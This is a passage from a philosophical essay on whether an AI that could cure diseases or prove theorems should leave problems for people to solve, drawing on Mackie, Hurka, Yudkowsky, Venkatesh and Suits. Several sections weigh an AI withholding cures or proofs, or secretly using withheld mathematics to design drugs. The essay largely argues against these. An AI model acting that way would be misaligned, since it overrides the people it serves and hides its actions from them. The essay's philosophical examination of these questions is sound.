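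The philosopher J. L. Mackie describes an aim like this in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), where he looks for ways a believer might reconcile God with the existence of evil. He calls pain and misery first-order evils, and pleasure and happiness first-order goods. Sympathy with someone's pain is a second-order good, which exists only where there is a first-order evil to respond to. The believer then claims that second-order goods matter more and outweigh the misery they involve. A benevolent person tries to reduce misery, but on this account God tries to increase benevolence, and Mackie suggests calling God's aim a third-order good.

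Mackie then considered an objection close to the self-defeat argument. If benevolence is valuable only as a means to happiness, the objection goes, it would be absurd to preserve misery for the sake of benevolence. Mackie did not pursue this objection, because a believer can deny with some plausibility that benevolence is only a means. Lederman would deny it too. So the self-defeat argument needs a different premise, one about how the value of helping depends on the need.

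Mackie pointed out that a God of this kind is not benevolent in the ordinary sense, since he is not trying to reduce misery, and that some believers might find this disturbing. Patients would find it disturbing in an AI, and could fairly complain that it cared about the nurses and not about them. Such an AI would not be inconsistent, but its patients would have good reason to want a different one.

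Mackie thought the fatal objection was that misery also gives people the chance to behave badly. Malevolence, cruelty, callousness and cowardice are second-order evils, and they must be the important evils if second-order goods are the important goods. Allowing strokes to continue so that nurses can be kind also allows a spiteful nurse to leave a frightened man alone until morning.

The AI could prevent most of the neglect by stepping in whenever a nurse was about to fail, but then her help would lose the importance that the patient's stroke was meant to give it. The more her help matters to him, the more she can hurt him by neglecting him. Believers usually answer Mackie by arguing that God could not give people free will without letting them misuse it. Someone could defend relying on nurses in the same way, but patients would suffer when nurses misused their freedom, even though a machine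 could have cared for them instead.

### Good where there is need

Helping might be good in itself without giving anyone a reason to create a need. Similarly, when one friend has insulted another, a sincere apology is good, and may be worth something apart from the peace it restores, but nobody should insult a friend in order to apologise. The apology has *conditional value*, which means that it is good if a certain condition holds, but that this is no reason to bring the condition about.

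A similar choice comes up in theories about what makes a life go well. Hurka's (2014) survey *Value Theory* discusses the view that a person's good consists in getting what she wants. One version says that the combination of a desire and its satisfaction is good, which implies that everyone should develop intense desires that are certain to be satisfied, such as the desire that grass be green. Most people who hold the view avoid this implication by treating the desire as only a condition. If she wants something, it is good that she gets it, but nothing is gained by giving her more things to want.

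If need and relief are good as a package, then making people thirsty and bringing them water improves the world, at least a little. If need is only a condition for help to be good, then bringing water to a thirsty man is good, and there is nothing wrong with a world where nobody is thirsty. The second view is much closer to how people behave. The World Health Organization's 1980 declaration that smallpox was gone also meant the end of smallpox nursing, but hardly anyone can have wished for another outbreak for the nurses' sake. The nurses had plenty of other patients, but that doesn't suggest they would have wanted an outbreak if they had been out of work.

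This supplies the missing premise in the self-defeat argument. Even if kindness is good for its own sake, need is only a condition for it, and an arranger who creates need in order to have more kindness mistakenly treats need as a goal.

Compassion may be a harder case than apology, because it seems to be part of a good character and not just a way of putting things right. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that courage and compassion are admirable in themselves and that both involve awareness of something bad. Pity for someone's happiness would not be admirable. He concluded that if nobody were aware of evil, some admirable things would be lost.

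But being aware of an evil doesn't require the evil to be real. Moore says later in *The Ideal* that compassion for an actual evil contains an element that is exactly the same when the evil is imaginary. He also sees no reason to think that an actual evil, together with the right attitude towards it, is ever good on the whole. A reader who cries over Anna Karenina has some of what makes compassion valuable, though no real person has died. On Moore's view, people who wanted to keep compassion alive in a world without strokes would need novels and history, and perhaps a few people like Margit who remember. Margit tells Jamil what happened to her, and her words mean little more to him than a theorem would. He holds her hand anyway, reasoning that he doesn't have to understand her suffering to comfort her.

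### Six nurses and one stroke

Thomas Hurka counts virtue as a good, but he thinks a good attitude always has less value than the thing it is directed at. Compassion for someone's pain therefore cannot be as good as the pain is bad. Similarly, he thinks it is good for someone to feel ashamed of a vicious impulse, but it would have been better to have neither the impulse nor the shame.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's suffering has a value of −10 and one nurse's compassion for him has a value of +2. The total is −8, which is worse than the zero we would have if he had never been ill, as Hurka's principle requires. But if six nurses feel compassion for him, and the values simply add up, the total is −10 + 12 = +2. It would then be better that he had the stroke and six nurses felt compassion for him than that he had never been ill. Each nurse's compassion is still worth far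 less than the suffering is bad, so Hurka's principle holds for each of them.

Hurka's principle, as he states it, compares one attitude with its object. His reason for it seems to apply equally to six nurses, because it is no easier to believe that pain with many sympathisers is better than no pain. So the natural repair is to require that the total value of everyone's compassion for a pain be less than the pain's badness. One way to do this is to count each additional nurse's compassion as worth four-fifths of the previous nurse's. The first adds 2, the second 1.6 and the third 1.28, and the total approaches 10 but never reaches it, however many nurses there are.

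| Compassionate nurses | Total if every nurse adds 2 | Total if each adds four-fifths as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −8 |
| 2 | −6 | −6.4 |
| 5 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 6 | +2 | −2.6 |
| 20 | +30 | −0.1 |

This works, but it looks ad hoc. The sixth nurse may be as kind as the first, yet her compassion counts for about a third as much because she came later. That is odd if the numbers measure how good it is that she cares, though it might be fair if they measured what she does, since a sixth nurse at a bedside mostly gets in the way.

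Hurka's own discussion of adding up value suggests that something is wrong with the simple sum. He describes addition as the simplest way to combine the value in different people's lives, then shows that it leads to conclusions many people find repugnant. For example, it ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. The case of the six nurses raises the same problem on a small scale, because many little goods outweigh something that matters much more. Averaging doesn't help, because the average over the patient and his nurses is also slightly above zero. Hurka rejects averaging for pain in any case, since it implies that adding a new pain could improve things if the pain was milder than the existing average. He finds difficulties in every view he considers.

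He does describe two ideas that someone could use against the sum. One is that intense pain deserves extra weight, but this only raises the number of nurses needed. If the stroke counts as −20, eleven nurses are enough to bring the total to +2. The other is Moore's principle of organic unities, which says that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts are worth separately. A philosopher could say that a man's suffering and a crowd's compassion for it form such a whole, and that it is worth less than the sum. The principle allows that answer but doesn't show that it is right.

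A more convincing reply starts from what else the six nurses could be doing. Hurka thinks it is also virtuous to take pleasure in another person's happiness. Suppose the man never has his stroke and spends an afternoon in his garden that is worth +10 to him, with six friends who are glad to see him enjoying it. If each friend's gladness is worth +2, the total is +22, whereas the sickbed with all six nurses comes to only +2. The arithmetic that was supposed to justify the stroke therefore favours the garden by twenty points. Someone could deny that gladness is worth as much as compassion, but even if it were worth nothing, the garden would still be ahead by eight points.

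The six +2s come from compassion, which includes wanting the pain to stop. If the nurses learned that the AI could prevent the stroke, compassionate nurses would ask it to, and nurses who asked it not to would not be compassionate. The sum therefore comes to +2 only if the compassionate nurses have no say in whether the AI prevents the stroke.

Even if creating a need did more good than harm overall, that would not settle whether anyone may create it. Hurka notes that many philosophers think it wrong to kill one innocent person intentionally even to save five. Anyone who accepts that is unlikely to allow an AI to give a man a stroke merely so that six nurses, who are in no danger, can have a chance to be kind.

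Some Aristotelians think Hurka starts from the wrong figures. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the view that virtue is valuable in a different way from good states of affairs, and in some sense more valuable, against criticisms it attributes to Hurka. If this view is right, either +2 is too low a value for the nurse's compassion, or her compassion and the patient's suffering can't be measured on a common scale. But a virtue is a trait of character, and the nurse is still compassionate when she has no patients. An Aristotelian who wanted people to be ill so that she could exercise her compassion would have to explain how this differs from starting a war in order to be brave.

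Hurka (2001), in *Virtue, vice and value*, applies his theory to a political version of this dispute, over how much a society should leave to private charity and how much to the welfare state. A state pension takes away a neighbour's chance to keep an old widow from going hungry, but the widow might reasonably prefer the pension. There may be respectable objections to state pensions, such as their cost or the limits of what officials do well, but it is a much worse objection that the widow's hunger would have prompted her neighbour to be generous.

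### What an AI should leave for people to fix

An AI's ability to fix a problem doesn't mean that it should. Yudkowsky thinks that a friendly superintelligence should deal with the problems where a quick solution matters more than people solving them "by our own efforts". A stroke is clearly such a problem, but a child's difficulty in learning to ride a bicycle probably isn't, even if a machine could put the skill straight into her brain.

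Nate Soares, who has long worked on AI safety, makes a similar argument in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* People often tell him that a life without problems would be terrible, and he completely agrees. He says an AI that aggressively solved everyone's problems could take all the joy and meaning out of life. He guesses that a good future would leave people with real decisions, obstacles to overcome and the chance to make a mess of things, but would end senseless death and stop a moment's carelessness from causing something horrific and irreversible. He doesn't claim to know exactly where the line falls between problems to keep and problems to solve.

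A commenter on Soares's post distinguished problems that people tackle because they want the solution from those they tackle because they enjoy working on them. Cancer is the first kind, and the commenter thought no sane person would refuse to press a button that ended it, however inspiring the research had been. But the commenter suspected that much of the excitement of the second kind comes from the stakes, since a puzzle is more absorbing when civilisation depends on it. If so, an AI that solved only the serious problems would also make the remaining ones duller.

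The word "our" raises a further difficulty for helping. A girl who learns to ride a bicycle by her own efforts has the problem and also gets the benefit of solving it, but when a nurse helps a patient, the patient has the problem and the nurse gets that benefit. Nearly everything Soares wants to keep is like the bicycle, since people who make their own decisions mostly suffer from their own mistakes. It is much easier to justify leaving people with obstacles of their own, including dangers they accept for themselves in places set aside for the purpose, than leaving one person in trouble so that another can help him. It seems right to ask the person in trouble before doing that.

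Someone in need would often want another person to help him. A man whose wife has left him might want his brother to come and sit in the kitchen, even though an AI could say wiser things and would be more patient. He partly needs the brother himself, whom the AI can't replace, so it isn't holding back just to give the brother something to do. In other cases the AI could do the job better, but the job is small enough for that not to matter. If a father makes a rather bad soup for a daughter with a cold, she doesn't lose much. Lederman suggests that some of the work of caring for one another is like this, unlike ending a deadly disease, and that the value of doing it for each other might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

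These small needs may be enough to answer Hick's doubt about children. Mackie, discussing a different argument, says that even if good could not exist without evil as its counterpart, a minute dose of evil would do. Similarly, if children need to come across other people's troubles to become kind, they will find plenty in any playground, where children get left out of games and upset about lost toys. This probably would not have persuaded Hick, who argued that if God removed the worst evils, the next worst would seem just as intolerable, and so on until none were left. He may be right about how it would feel, but that is no reason to have kept smallpox, and people can decide to remove the serious evils and leave the minor ones.

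It is less clear whether anyone could learn real courage from losses as small as a lost toy. Hick might be right that a person who had never met anything worse would be kind in a rather shallow way, and no one has tested this by raising children in such a world. But a parent who believed it would need other people, with children of their own, to be seriously ill so that her son could become a deeper person.

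Benevolence also includes making people happier than they already are. Hurka counts pursuing another person's pleasure as virtuous, whether or not the person was suffering before. Abigail, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post, wrote that she enjoys serving other people and could do it by entertaining them if nobody were in danger. She would be content to sing something simple acceptably and give one person a moment's enjoyment. An AI could presumably sing much better, so her plan depends on someone wanting to hear her in particular or not minding that the singing is only acceptable.

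Yudkowsky admits that this would be a large change for altruists. No solvable problem would be so urgent that it made no difference whether a person or a machine solved it. He thinks altruists would still have friends and family to care about, along with truth, art and freedom, and could still look around to see what needed doing. If all goes well, he says, eventually nobody anywhere will be as badly off as dozens of the people one now passes in the street, so he advises anyone who would like to have saved a life to do it soon. He concedes that this is not the purest motive but considers it useful.

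The nurse would have less to do in such a world than she does now, and her work would seldom be a matter of life and death, unless people agreed to create needs for one another. Much of her work would depend on who was asking for help and whether they wanted it from her. At the end of Egan's story, the other players carry Margit towards the river and ask her to tell them about her life. She has spent centuries hiding her memories to protect the others, and at first she shouts at them to leave her alone, but then she says that she is seven thousand years old and wants to learn to swim.

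## Whether problems should be left unsolved so that people can discover

The worst thing about leaving strokes for nurses to treat was that it sacrificed patients for the nurses' benefit. Leaving a problem in number theory open for the benefit of mathematicians need not sacrifice anyone, because it is harder to say whom an open problem harms. A few hundred specialists would love to know the answer, but billions of people have never heard of the question and are no worse off for it.

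The self-defeat argument still has some force. It would be odd for a number theorist who is trying to settle a conjecture to hope that nobody ever does, so that she could keep working on it. But an AI's proof doesn't end ignorance the way a cure ends an illness, because people still have to work out for themselves why the theorem is true.

How much the number theorist loses when an AI answers her question depends on what she wanted from her work. She may have wanted to be the first to know, to find something other people could use, to understand why the theorem holds, or to spend her days searching. Most researchers want all of these, and they don't have to choose between them until someone else has the answer, because working on an unsolved problem serves every one of these aims.

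### Being first and being useful

Priority is the easiest to destroy, because only the first person to make a discovery has it. Lederman, who grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life, compares the present to the end of polar exploration. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogs. Robert Falcon Scott, who had abandoned his motor sledges and hauled his supplies by hand, arrived a month later and was devastated to be there "without the reward of priority". Lederman expects AI systems to make the remaining intellectual discoveries. One of his readers, a physicist, plans to take up cave exploration if that happens, because deep caves are among the last places where people can map something nobody has seen, though he admits that this will work only until robots improve.

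Lederman has nevertheless come to think that being first has no value of its own. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, which saved thousands and perhaps millions of lives. If people in the distant future learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, Lederman doesn't believe anyone would think Fleming's life had been worse for that, since Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien relieved none. He concludes that discoveries matter for their consequences, and he counts the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself among them.

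The alien is a rather convenient rival, though, because it told nobody on Earth. Fleming was still the first human to know about penicillin, and his patients still needed him. Neither would have been true if an AI had found penicillin first and announced it. A better test would be a human rival who kept quiet, and the history of mathematics has one. János Bolyai, a young Hungarian army officer, worked out a geometry in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails, and he published it in 1832. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician of the time, wrote that he couldn't praise the work without praising himself, because he had been having the same ideas for decades. Gauss had published none of them. Bolyai was crushed, and he published no more mathematics. Yet his geometry was as good as it had been before Gauss's letter, and it was still new to nearly everyone who read it.

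Bolyai's case supports Lederman's view of the value of priority, but it also suggests that Lederman's conclusion would have given Bolyai little comfort. It gives Lederman little comfort either. He says he was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it, and brought up to believe the prize goes to whoever is first. He thinks a future culture will probably be right to drop that belief, but he doesn't expect to stop grieving.

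Yudkowsky's *Joy in Discovery* opens with a possibly apocryphal story about a physicist, perhaps Fritz Houtermans or Hans Bethe. When his girlfriend remarked on how beautiful the stars were, he told her that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone. Yudkowsky objects to the idea that only one person can have the physicist's joy, not to the joy itself. If he is right about physics, the universe is so large that someone, somewhere, has already answered every answerable question, and nobody on Earth has ever been the first to discover anything. He thinks it would be absurd to give up the joy of discovery for that reason, and concludes that a question is still a mystery to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

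A reader replied that someone nearby who knows the answer is different, because they can tell you. An AI differs from Lederman's alien in the same way. Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying that the joy of telling one's civilisation something new is generally available only once for each discovery.

Keeping problems open would do little to help people who want to be first to a discovery. If Amundsen had camped a mile from the South Pole and waited for Scott to pass, Scott would have been first, but he would have been furious when he found out. If an AI has a proof and keeps it quiet, a mathematician who later finds one isn't first. She would only believe she was, as János Bolyai did about non-Euclidean geometry until Gauss wrote that he had worked out the same ideas years earlier.

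The self-defeat argument applies in full to the practical use of discoveries. A discovery is no less useful if an AI makes it first, and people get to use it sooner. The person who would have discovered it loses her part in providing it. William Shanks, a 19th-century British mathematician, spent years calculating a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers by hand, working in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could have produced the table in a day. Lederman feels sad about those mornings but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. Delaying the computer to keep people like Shanks useful would have kept useful tables from everyone who needed them.

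### Understanding what the machine has proved

Many mathematicians say that theorems were never quite their goal. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Thurston thought that measuring progress by counting theorems was a mistake, a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes. He wrote that mathematicians produce human understanding. On this view, most of the work of mathematics would remain even if an AI proved every conjecture in number theory.

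An AI's proof might even leave people more work than a human author's would. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how experienced mathematicians react to the "smell" of a proof before they check its steps. A good proof gives its reader a sense of which parts are crucial, what is new, and where else the method might work. They worry that an AI trained only to produce formally correct arguments could write "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but teach their readers surprisingly little.

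Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, gives a small example in the 2025 essay *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*. Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof had solved a problem that asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* stays the same once *n* is large enough. The pair *a* = 2, *b* = 1 fails, for instance, because the divisor keeps switching between 3 and 1. The only pair that works is *a* = *b* = 1.

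Venkatesh did what number theorists usually do and looked at remainders after division by one prime at a time. This showed him that the trouble came from primes that divide *ab* + 1, and he worked out the rest from there. AlphaProof began with *ab* + 1. The proof from that point can be very short:

1. For some large values of *n*, *ab* + 1 divides both *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a*. If their greatest common divisor never changes, *ab* + 1 must divide it for every large *n*.
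2. For other large values of *n*, the two numbers leave the same remainders as *b* + 1 and *a* + 1 when divided by *ab* + 1. So *ab* + 1 must divide those as well.
3. It can't divide a smaller positive number, so *a* and *b* must both be 1.

A reader can check all of this and still have no idea why anyone would think of *ab* + 1. Venkatesh doesn't know why AlphaProof used it either, and suggests that it may have tried many numbers to see which helped. But he says a trained number theorist can get from one argument to the other without much difficulty. AlphaProof's answer didn't stop him from understanding the problem in his own way.

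Getting that understanding takes work even when the answer is available. The number theorist Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine (2025) that his own comes from "getting your hands dirty" and not from the bigger picture. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that months of struggle give a discoverer an understanding that other people can't get just by hearing the answer, though they can get it by spending months on the problem themselves, in its historical context, after someone has solved it. This makes sense if understanding consists of abilities. The philosophy of mathematics paper *Mathematical Understanding* proposes that it consists of the abilities that make mathematical reasoning possible. A student or a neural network might have these abilities, and a number theorist doesn't lose any of hers when an AI acquires them.

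A less direct danger is that mathematicians may invent fewer concepts if computers can do their calculations. Venkatesh points out that they invent concepts partly to avoid long calculations. In one of his papers, he and a co-author built an elaborate theory to decide whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says they wouldn't have made the effort if a machine could have given them the answer.

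His history of number theory contains a better example. Heinrich Weber, a German algebraist who did enormous calculations by hand, preferred a set of functions that most number theorists have since abandoned for a single, more elegant one. Weber's functions gave him much simpler values. One of them is a solution of *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x* − 2 = 0, while the modern function's value at the same point solves an equation whose last coefficient has fifteen digits. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, used the relationships between Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's. If Weber had had a computer, he would have had little reason to care about simpler values, and Heegner might not have had the functions he needed.

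This is a better reason for withholding answers than any based on priority, but it is hard to act on, because nobody could have known in advance that Weber's laborious arithmetic would help Heegner, and most such arithmetic has helped nobody. Mathematicians who already have an answer can also build a theory that explains it, if they want one and somebody will pay them to do it. Venkatesh doesn't suggest withholding answers from anyone. He expects machines to change the concepts of mathematics so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future might hardly understand each other, and he points out that something similar happened several times in the twentieth century. He thinks people will still want mathematics for the certainty and agreement it makes possible, and he urges mathematicians to put much more effort into explaining it to outsiders.

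Lederman agrees that some truths, perhaps including mathematical ones, are good to understand no matter who found them first. He fears that the AI's work will be as far beyond people as human work is beyond a cockroach. If that happened, people would lose much of the understanding they hoped for, but withholding the answers wouldn't help, because people couldn't have found them on their own.

### Whether the search needs something to find

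Some people value the search for an answer more than the understanding it brings. *Math after AI* (2026), an essay by a researcher who feels both excitement and grief about how AI is changing mathematics, suggests that nobody would stay in the field without finding the process satisfying. Scientific American's *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* reports that the number theorist Michael Harris thinks of mathematics as "a free, creative activity" that people pursue for the joy of discovery and insight.

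Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, the German playwright and critic, made an extreme case for searching in 1778, during a quarrel over whether the Gospels' accounts of the Resurrection agree. He wrote that a person's worth depends on honest effort to reach the truth, not on having it. He thought searching enlarges a person's powers, while possession makes people idle and proud. He imagined God offering him a choice between all truth, held in the right hand, and only the constant drive towards it, held in the left, on the condition that he would always make mistakes. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left hand, because pure truth was for God alone.

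An AI that could answer every question would be offering something like the truth that God holds in his right hand in Lessing's parable. Lessing wanted the truth but turned it down because he wanted his own powers to grow. That reason keeps his choice from being self-defeating, though it means that truth was never his only aim. He also chose only for himself and didn't ask God to withhold the truth from everyone else.

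About forty years earlier, David Hume had asked why people enjoy finding things out (*A Treatise of Human Nature*, book 2, part 3, section 10). He noticed that people like to follow a mathematician's proof but would get little pleasure from merely being told the result, even by someone they trusted completely. Getting an answer from a reliable AI is much like being told the result. Hume thought that most of the pleasure came from using one's mind on something difficult. Yet difficulty isn't enough by itself, because there are countless difficult sums that nobody wants to do.

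Hume explained the pleasure of inquiry by comparing it to hunting. A rich man will spend hours hunting partridges and pheasants, but gets no satisfaction from shooting crows and magpies, which he considers useless. He doesn't need the meat, and he would ignore a far larger profit from something else. He enjoys the exercise and the uncertainty, but only while he is after something that seems worth having. Hume said much the same about gamblers, who will pass up a certain gain in order to play, but find the game dull when there is no money on it.

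The rich man enjoys hunting pheasants even though he could buy one at the market. The number theorist may likewise still enjoy looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after an AI has found one, but each pheasant makes another dinner, whereas there is only one Riemann hypothesis to settle. It therefore depends on what she wants from the proof. If she wants the world to know whether the hypothesis is true, the AI has already achieved that. But it hasn't given her her own understanding of why the hypothesis is true, and if that is what she wants, it is worth as much to her as it ever was.

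University budgets may threaten mathematicians' search for answers more than the AI's answers do. Harris wrote in *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* that the most immediate threat to human mathematics was the automation of teaching, because institutions would then no longer need mathematicians. *Math after AI* notes that mathematicians and scientists depended for centuries on patrons, as Galileo did on the Medicis. A rich society could choose to pay people to search without hiding what an AI had found.

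### A drug and a theorem

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and an AI could supply a cure today that human researchers would take fifteen years to find. Withholding the cure would lead to 150,000 deaths. If 3,000 researchers are working on the disease, it would also preserve 45,000 years of their work, but more than three people would die for each of those years. It is hard to think of any view of the value of research that would justify this. Even a six-month delay, to let a team that had almost found the cure finish its work, would lead to 5,000 deaths.

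Even if the AI's drug were released, the researchers could still try to discover why it worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until the pharmacologist John Vane found the explanation in 1971. The researchers would have lost the race to find a cure, but their patients would be alive while they studied the drug.

Suppose the AI could prove a theorem with no known use, which mathematicians would otherwise prove in fifteen years. Nobody would die if it withheld the proof. Some people would mind, such as an eighty-year-old number theorist who has wondered about the question all her life and wants to know the answer before she dies. Others would get fifteen more years of a search they love, and might come up with ideas they would never have needed if they had known the answer. Her curiosity doesn't obviously count for more or less than their enjoyment, so there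 is at least a case for withholding the proof, whereas there is none for withholding the drug.

A theorem with no known use may later turn out to have one. In 1940 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would for many years. In 1977 three researchers at MIT based an encryption method on the properties of large primes, and versions of it later protected bank payments and military messages. Hardy knew as much about number theory as anyone alive and did not foresee this, so anyone who judges a theorem useless could easily be wrong.

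A risk that is small for each theorem can also be large for a policy of withholding many. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that withholding a theorem will lead to as many deaths as withholding the drug. The expected number of deaths is then 0.15, which a defender of withholding might reasonably ignore. If the AI withholds 10,000 theorems on the same grounds, the expected number is 1,500. These figures are invented, and the true risk may be far lower, but leaving mathematicians enough to do would require withholding a great many theorems.

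A defender could reply that an AI with the proof can look for uses and release the theorem as soon as it finds one, or use the theorem itself to design a better drug without telling the mathematicians. This reply gets stronger as AI improves, and in a post-instrumental world the AI might almost never miss a use. But if it used the theorem secretly, people would be taking drugs whose design rested on mathematics that the AI had deliberately kept from them and that they could not check.

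### Declining to look

The number theorist, rather than the AI, could decide whether she finds out the answer, like the scientist in Bernard Suits's book about games who declines to look one up. The AI could publish its proof, and she could leave it unread while the woman of eighty read it the same afternoon. Both would get most of what they want, and nobody would have to decide whether the theorem is useless.

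Not looking up an available solution takes some self-control. One reader of *Joy in Discovery* could no longer enjoy computer adventure games, which he used to struggle with for weeks, because the solutions were now online and he couldn't help looking when he got frustrated. A mathematician who has been stuck for three years would find it much harder not to look. She could ask a colleague to lock the proof away, or ask the AI not to tell her until a date she chose. If the AI then refused to tell her early, it would be helping her keep her own resolution, which is very different from refusing because it thought the struggle was good for her.

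She would also need other people not to reveal answers to her. Learning that a conjecture is false can ruin years spent trying to prove it, and she might learn this from a headline. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker describes putting off an essay about AI and mathematics because of news that a computer had checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nearly putting it off again the next week because of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians could reasonably ask for warnings before such announcements, as people do before hearing how a film ends. Klowden and Tao fear a flood of correct, new results that don't build anyone's intuition, so mathematicians could also ask journals to release such results at a pace readers can absorb, while leaving the full archive open to anyone who doesn't want to wait.

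Withholding answers seems most natural with students, since teachers already do it. Klowden and Tao report that many students now turn to AI almost at once, and get the right answers without developing the skill the exercise was meant to teach. They also worry that people who let their abilities decay could become unable to monitor or even understand powerful AI systems. That is a serious reason to make students struggle with problems themselves. But they can practise on problems whose answers their teachers and past students already know, so it isn't a reason to leave any problem unsolved.

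There may be an exception for small open problems that help students move from exercises to research. Young mathematicians have often gained the confidence to try something harder by solving problems that nobody needs solved, like many of those the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. An AI is likely to solve these early. A student who knows that the answer is in an archive may not gain the same confidence from finding it again, although if she finds it without looking, she has learned the same thing about her ability.

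Someone who avoids looking up a known answer still isn't working on a question that nobody has answered. To have that experience, they need everyone else to remain ignorant too, including people who would much rather know. Another of Yudkowsky's readers said that he works on problems mainly to stop feeling confused, and would happily learn the answers from textbooks after others had done the work. He was alarmed at the idea of hiding knowledge from people to make their lives more fun. It is hard to see what good reason the number theorist could give him for keeping him confused.

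According to a second-hand summary of a 2025 interview, Bostrom suggested leaving some small mysteries unsolved. Whether this is a good idea depends on what counts as small and who decides which ones to leave. A mystery can be large for mathematicians and matter to nobody else, while a minor question about an enzyme could hold up a treatment. Judging that a question is safe to leave requires a good idea of what would follow from the answer, and the AI may be the only one that has it. The AI could at least publish a list of the questions it was leaving alone and answer any of them for whoever asked. A number theorist could then keep working on her conjecture for as long as she liked, provided that nobody who had asked for the answer told her.

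## The view that arranged tasks can give real purpose

A number theorist who looks for her own proof without reading the AI's has chosen an obstacle she could remove at any time. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people do this whenever they play a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he argued that games are what people would have left in a world without needs, and that a life spent playing them would be ideal. If he was even partly right, people could eliminate strokes and still have something to do. They could arrange tasks for themselves and each other, and those tasks might be worth doing.

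### What makes something a game

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, defined playing a game by four elements:

1. **A goal** that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball being in a hole or a boxer staying down for a count of ten.
2. **Permitted means** of reaching it. Shooting the other boxer through the head would keep him down, but it would not win the match.
3. **Rules that forbid the most efficient means.** They have to leave some way through, however. If runners may not leave the track and the finish line is somewhere else, there is no race.
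4. **An attitude**, which is that the players knowingly accept these rules so that the activity can take place.

His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

He illustrates the attitude with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, but a rule forbids him to go through B, which is the quickest way. When he learns that there are no dragons at B to justify the rule, he starts a petition against it. Jones is also going to C but refuses to sign, because he doesn't much care about being there. He wants to reach C before Robinson does, without going through B, and he would have no race if the rule were abolished.

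The same activity can therefore be a game for one person and not for another. In his half of *Games and the Good*, written with Tasioulas, Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. He would much rather have the machine, so he isn't playing. A nurse who turns her patients by hand because her hospital has nothing better isn't playing either. But if the hospital has a machine and she switches it off because she loves nursing, her shift meets all four of Suits's conditions for a game, and the patient, who never agreed to play, becomes something like equipment in it. *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015), which defends the view that the best life is one a person plays as a game, adds that such a life is a better game if everyone in it is a player.

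Suits also describes a small arranged task. Someone who enjoys running rarely gets to run in ordinary life, except to catch a bus. Suits says that if he leaves home late on purpose so that he has to run, he has created a game. The game seems harmless unless missing the bus would matter, as it would if he were going to see his mother in hospital.

### Striver and Seeker

In Suits's Utopia, machines provide whatever anyone asks for, and people no longer have even psychological troubles. Suits concludes that morality has no role there, since there are no wrongs to put right or harm to prevent. Two of his Utopians find that they want to work anyway.

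John Striver decides to build houses. He could have a house at once by asking for it telepathically, but he prefers carpentry because it takes skill. William Seeker wants to make scientific discoveries. The computers already hold the answers, but he does experiments instead of consulting them. Each man has a goal and gives up the easiest way of reaching it for the sake of the activity, so by Suits's definition, Striver's carpentry and Seeker's science have become games.

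Hurka thinks such games have real value because doing something difficult is good in itself, and so is loving it for its difficulty, whether or not anyone needs the result. But he thinks Striver lacks something that an ordinary carpenter has. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who spends his life trying to save Venice. If Venice survives because of him, even after his death, his life has gone better than if the city had sunk. Achieving something good gives the effort value beyond that of simply achieving one's goal. A Utopian who went through a doctor's whole routine to cure a disease that pressing a button would have cured would miss out on this added value. Hurka still thinks a Utopia of games could be better on balance than a world where people need doctors.

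Few philosophers accept Suits's claim that playing games is the best life. Carlson and Bolt, in *Grasshopper Theology*, complain that he mostly asserts it, and they repeat another philosopher's question about why anyone in Utopia would choose football over a good book. Arranged tasks can give people a purpose without being the best thing in life, so this objection can be set aside. Yorke (2019) raises a more difficult objection in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, arguing that people today cannot imagine a post-instrumental culture and so have no rational reason to believe Suits about what would be ideal in it. He may be right, but the same problem applies to a pessimist who is sure that life there would be bleak.

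Suits had doubts of his own. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper foresees Utopians deciding that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". In the passage, which Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, they first convince themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, then persuade others, and eventually pass a law against using the computers. After a while everyone considers carpentry and science vital work, and games become a pastime again. Vossen (2020) argues in *Envisioning Utopia* that Suits leaves his readers to choose between delusion and oblivion. She proposes a way out through the experience of being "in the zone", when a player is completely absorbed. Absorption might well keep people from despair, but that wouldn't settle whether the despair was justified.

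If Hurka is right, the carpenters noticed that one kind of value was missing from their lives and wrongly concluded that all of it was. The law also makes most of their delusion true. Once nobody may use the computers, people really will go without houses if the carpenters stop, and those still waiting for a house have no shelter in the meantime. The carpenters are wrong only in thinking that this was unavoidable.

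### Taking up a goal for the sake of the struggle

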